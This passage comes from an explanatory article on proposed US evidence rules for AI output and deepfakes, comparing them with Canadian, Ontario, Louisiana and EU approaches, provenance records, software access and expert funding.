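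Under the note, a judge should in most cases exclude output from a process that no one can explain. But an expert could overcome the problem by describing how the developers trained the system and offering validation studies with a low error rate. Developers of speaker recognition would have to rely on that exception, because nobody can explain how a neural network arrived at a particular score. The note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it.

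The list is more specific than the text of Rule 702, but it would officially apply only when no expert testifies. The voice practitioner in *Ahmed*, the linguists in the authorship cases and the landlord's analyst would all count as experts, so Rule 702 would govern their evidence even if they relied on the same software. A judge could still use the list to assess that evidence, but a party that can afford an expert witness might face less detailed questions about its software than one that can't.

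### Rule 901(c), step by step

Rule 901(c) would apply when a party claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item. It has two steps:

1. The challenger must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. Otherwise the judge makes no inquiry, and the usual low test of authenticity applies.
2. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. If that party fails, the jury never sees the item.

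The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial. The rule would also cover items that need no authenticating witness today, such as newspapers.

The tenant's video shows the landlord kicking in her door, and the landlord's detector flags it as fake. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine file. Judges don't usually put numbers on such decisions, but made-up numbers show how the steps work. Suppose the rest of the evidence suggests a 10% chance that the video is fake.

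| Evidence before the judge | Chance that the video is fake | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the analysis of the file | 10% | No inquiry |
| Add the detector's flag | 67% | The tenant must now prove authenticity |
| Then add the original file on her phone, with records 20 times as probable if the video is genuine | 9% | Admitted |
| Or add only her own testimony, 1.5 times as probable if the video is genuine | 57% | Excluded |

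The last row differs most from current law, under which the tenant's testimony would normally be enough. According to the draft note, a witness's knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because an honest witness may mistake a deepfake for a genuine recording. If the tenant has lost her phone, she could be unable to use a genuine video as evidence.

The first step also depends on the detector's error rate. If the video had gone through a messaging app and the flag's likelihood ratio was only 3, the chance of a fake would rise to 25%. The landlord would probably need more evidence, such as a parking receipt from across town. But the judge has to ask what a reasonable juror could find, and that depends heavily on how likely the juror could reasonably think a fake was before considering the flag. A juror who reasonably started at one in three would reach 60%.

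The draft doesn't settle whether the landlord's sworn denial is enough to get an inquiry. The note says only that a broad claim of "deepfake" is not enough. "Sufficient to support a finding" is the standard that Rule 901 already sets for authentication, and the tenant meets it by swearing that she filmed the scene. By the same logic, the landlord might meet it by swearing that he was never there. Anyone willing to lie under oath could then force an inquiry. But if a sworn denial isn't enough, an innocent person who can't afford an analyst may never get one.

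The rule is also limited to generative AI. It would not cover a skillful edit made in ordinary software, or the false recording in the Texas prosecution if the informant staged the scene with real people. Someone who can show that a video is false, but not how it was made, might therefore fail at the first step. The committee is considering whether to extend the rule to all AI, which would help in some of these cases but not with a staged scene.

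Under the proposed rule, if a criminal defendant offered a video as an alibi and prosecutors produced evidence that it was a deepfake, the defendant would have to persuade the judge that it was probably genuine before any juror saw it. A defense lawyer would surely object that this requirement conflicts with the constitutional right to present a defense.

### The argument over acting now

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wanted the committee to act on Rule 707 because parties already offer AI output without an expert, especially in criminal cases. In the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, Fellows says the organization endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

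One witness for the January 15 hearing searched for cases in which someone had offered the conclusions of generative AI without an expert, and found none (U.S. Courts, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because most facial recognition and speaker recognition isn't generative AI, and a search of rulings finds only the uses that somebody challenged. Defendants can hardly challenge a tool without knowing that the police used it. The May redraft would help by requiring notice.

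All five witnesses on January 15 gave feedback on the draft, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) describes the lawyers as skeptical. The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The rule is redundant if judges already hold expert-like output to Rule 702, but the committee is concerned that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies.

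The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, supported the proposed rule's goal but argued in February that its text would encourage unreliable evidence. The 2025 version did give parties an approved way to offer AI output without an expert. The May redraft largely addresses this objection by allowing this only in exceptional circumstances.

Lawyers for Civil Justice asked whether evidence that a judge has admitted can be meaningfully tested at trial if no expert is available for cross-examination, a problem the redraft doesn't solve. Under the redraft, a party might use an expert to win admission before trial and then give the jury only the output. The note concedes that the lack of cross-examination is a concern, but suggests that the opponent could present reports, data and a rival expert, or show that the system had given inconsistent results. In *Ahmed*, for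 example, the defense could have pointed out that the same software gave likelihood ratios of 35 and 158 for the same video. But the defense learned of both results because an expert reported them, whereas a printout would have shown only one.

Some lawyers want a common standard because judges now improvise. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) cites as examples the dispute in the Rittenhouse trial over zooming in on video and *State v. Puloka*, in which a Washington state judge excluded an AI-enhanced video. Neither draft would have changed those rulings, because both trials were in state courts, which the federal rules do not bind, although many states model their own rules on them.

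The case for Rule 707 seems stronger than that for Rule 901(c). Rule 707 would stop a party from avoiding the reliability test by not calling an expert, and it would mainly burden parties who wanted to do that. Rule 901(c) would keep some people from using genuine recordings as evidence, and the number of fakes it would exclude is unknown.

### Where the drafts stand

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new Rule 707 yet, and to keep Rule 901(c) in reserve in case deepfakes became a real problem in court. It wanted technology experts and lawyers to examine both drafts at its autumn meeting, and hoped to learn whether either rule was needed.

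That meeting was scheduled for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026), which summarizes the official notices. On the same day, OpenAI warned the judiciary that reliable detection might never arrive. Soon afterward, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. It listed worries about burdens on litigators, technology that moves faster than rulemaking, and how to define AI.

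Neither AI draft is among the evidence amendments that the judiciary has put out for comment in 2026, which concern preliminary questions of fact and the public records of Indian tribes. The committee that supervises all the federal rules next meets on January 5, 2027.

A rule held in reserve could not take effect quickly. An amendment normally takes effect on December 1, more than two years after the judiciary publishes it for comment, because the committees, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress review it in turn. If the judiciary published either draft in August 2027, it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. By then, AI generators will have changed from those the drafters had in mind. The committee could shorten the wait by collecting public comments on Rule 901(c) now, even if it held back the finished rule.

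### Canada

Canadian authorities have relied more on guidance. On October 20, 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, released a document on digital evidence, as Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports. It contains checklists for three situations:

| Type of evidence | Example | Main concern |
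|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | An expert used AI-assisted software | Reliability |
| Unacknowledged | A party presents an AI-made video as a real one | Authenticity |
| Indirect | A witness used AI to draft an affidavit | Who answers for the content |

The US federal drafts don't address indirect evidence, which may be the most common kind. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that judges should ask whether the witness reviewed the document and can separate personal knowledge from what the software wrote. The words remain the witness's own evidence. Lee, a criminal defense lawyer, also sees the advice to listen for phrases such as "I received this video from another person" as a plan for cross-examination, because someone who has a file may be unable to vouch for what it shows.

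The guidance on detectors is consistent with the test results. It says judges may use a detector's result only as an aid, and a party that relies on one should explain the detector's method and error rates through an expert. It also warns judges against judging authenticity by eye, because newer fakes may lack the flaws that exposed the videos in *Mendones*.

A challenger needs some evidence, such as an unexplained edit, a missing original or a motive to fabricate. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage. This requirement resembles the first step of Rule 901(c), except that the judge weighs the challenge with the rest of the evidence and no fixed burden shifts to the other side.

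The guidance doesn't bind courts and can't change legislation. It advises judges not to treat routine use of a system as proof that its files are authentic. But a party who presents a fake file from a working phone can still rely on the Canada Evidence Act's presumption that the file is genuine until the other side offers evidence against it.

Ontario is going further in civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules under which a court could require a party that offers AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and evidence of its validity. The drafters were most concerned about unrepresentative samples and the kinds of discrimination that Ontario's human rights code prohibits. Unlike Rule 707, these rules seem to apply whether or not an expert testifies.

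The drafting committee found it hard to settle whether parties should have to disclose their prompts. Its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. The second wording invites a worse assessment of the employee. But a prompt can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the other side would have no automatic right to see it. The judge would decide whether to ask for it, and could exclude the evidence if the party refused.

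Ontario's proposed rule would presume undisclosed AI-generated material inadmissible once a court found that AI had produced it. The presumption would do little in hard cases, because the court must first decide whether AI produced the material. It could also apply to harmless edits. For example, a tenant who used her phone's AI to remove a stranger from the background of a photo of her broken door might have to argue for the photo's admission. The committee has sent a heavily revised version to the province's attorney general, and Lauwers expected the new text to appear in November 2026.

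Some Canadian tribunals prohibit AI material. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal bars parties from filing evidence that AI created or altered, and two labor boards bar AI-generated witness statements, according to Law360 Canada. A ban is easy for tribunals to administer and for honest people to follow. It gives a tribunal clear grounds to reject a known fake, but it doesn't help anyone detect fakes.

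### Louisiana and the European Union

Louisiana's Act 250, in force since August 2025, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it in court. A lawyer who knew or should have known that evidence was false or artificially manipulated, and offered it without disclosing this, can face contempt proceedings and professional discipline.

The law can make lawyers ask a client for the original phone instead of accepting a forwarded clip. But it has no rule for when judges should admit a disputed item, and "reasonable diligence" is hard to define when specialists can't recognize a good fake. It also can't be used to discipline people who represent themselves, like the plaintiffs in *Mendones*. For state judges elsewhere, the National Center for State Courts publishes bench cards, short lists of questions to ask in court, including *Evaluating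 acknowledged AI-generated evidence*.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates the tools themselves. It classifies as high-risk any AI system intended for police or prosecutors to use in evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal case. This category includes a deepfake detector in a police laboratory, but it is less clear whether it includes software that compares two voices. It would not cover the tools used by the landlord's analyst, who works for a private party in a civil dispute.

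The developer of a high-risk system must use training and test data that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, build the system to keep logs, and state how accurate it is. People must be able to oversee its use. These duties resemble the checklist in the note to Rule 707, but they apply before the police start using the tool, whether or not a defense lawyer raises them.

For most such tools, though, developers check their own compliance, and the EU keeps police systems in a non-public part of its register. The Act's preamble recognizes that suspects may struggle to get meaningful information about these systems and to challenge the results in court. Admissibility remains a matter for national law. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had delayed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2, 2027. Until then, defendants in the EU can't count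 on the logs or accuracy statements that the Act will require.

### Records of where a file came from

A provenance record shows where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The simplest is a log of everyone who has handled it. A stronger one uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash. If police calculate the hash of the tenant's video on the day they copy it, anyone can later recalculate it to confirm that the copy is unchanged.

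A hash can't show what happened before somebody calculated it. Newer systems start earlier. Under Content Credentials, a standard developed by a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, a camera can sign each photo or video with a secret key as it records. Compatible editing programs then add a signed entry for each change. An examiner can check the signatures without guessing whether the pixels look synthetic, so new generators don't make this test obsolete.

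A valid signature is reliable only if the device that made it is secure. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken. A signature also can't show that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photo of a staged fight or of a screen. Many phones and cameras don't sign files, and apps often remove the signature when people share a file.

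Missing credentials are therefore weak evidence of fakery today, but they could become damaging. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 10% of genuine videos reach court with intact credentials and 0.1% of fakes do. Credentials would then be 100 times as common among genuine videos as among fakes. Missing credentials would be only about 1.1 times as common among fakes as among genuine videos, so a court should almost ignore their absence. If 90% of genuine videos had credentials, missing ones would be about 10 times as common among fakes. People with old phones, or with only a forwarded copy, would then come under suspicion for reasons unrelated to their honesty.

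Brinsa argues that when a file can't be authenticated on its own, whoever holds its history wins. Rule 901(c) would increase this advantage, because a company with certified logs could meet the higher standard far more easily than a tenant could. The Canadian guidance offers a partial remedy by encouraging parties who can expect a dispute about authenticity to preserve files in their original format and disclose them early. An early court order to preserve the phone would often be more useful than a detector.

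### Testing and access to the software

Independent tests have exposed most of the weaknesses described in earlier sections, but vendors can restrict such tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* had to withhold which commercial product produced which result. The reference to research licenses in the note to Rule 707 could give vendors a reason to allow outside testing, if judges excluded results from products whose vendors refused it. This would work best for vendors that sell mainly to police laboratories, since those with other customers may not care whether courts accept their results.

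American courts have disagreed about how much the defense may learn about software used against a defendant. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused to order the maker of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures, to reveal the source code, because the code was a trade secret and the defense had not shown a need for it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code under a protective order, which limits who may see it. Another New Jersey decision, *State v. Arteaga* (2023), applied similar reasoning to facial recognition and gave a defendant access to information about the system that had helped to identify him.

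For neural networks, the right to run the software may matter more than the right to read its code. Reading a speaker recognition system's code reveals little about how often it confuses two men from the same town. An expert can measure that by running the same version on a few hundred suitable recordings. Giving experts access under a protective order would expose little of the vendor's secret, though the vendor would need to keep every version used in a pending case. But a vendor that works only through a contractor, or from another country, may be hard to compel. How Rule 707 would treat such vendors was one of the open questions in the January testimony.

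### Who pays for the other expert

Access is of little use to a defendant who can't pay an expert to use it. For the threatening call, a defense expert might have to run a full validation with recordings of local men, which costs far more than having the expert read the prosecution's report.

In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist when sanity will be a significant issue at trial. Courts have been inconsistent in extending this right to other kinds of experts. Federal judges can approve public money for any expert a poor defendant needs, but the defendant's lawyer has to ask and know enough to explain why the expert is needed.

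In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a defense lawyer's mistake about expert funding fell below the constitutional standard for legal representation. Prosecutors had relied on experts who said that bullets from three shootings came from a revolver found at the home of Anthony Ray Hinton's mother. Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for a defense expert, and hired one he considered inadequate because nobody better would work for that sum. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2015, after Hinton had spent nearly thirty years on death row and new tests could not match the bullets to the gun.

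The May redraft of Rule 707 could add to this problem. It would ordinarily require anyone offering AI output to provide an expert, including a defendant whose voice comparison points to somebody else. This would protect defendants when an officer presents AI output without an expert, but it could also keep out evidence in their favor unless judges approve funding for an expert or accept good validation studies instead.

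Parties in civil cases generally have no right to a publicly funded expert, so the tenant and the nurse would have to pay for one themselves. Federal Rule 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, but in most civil cases the parties pay. In a dispute over a broken door, the fee could easily exceed the damages.
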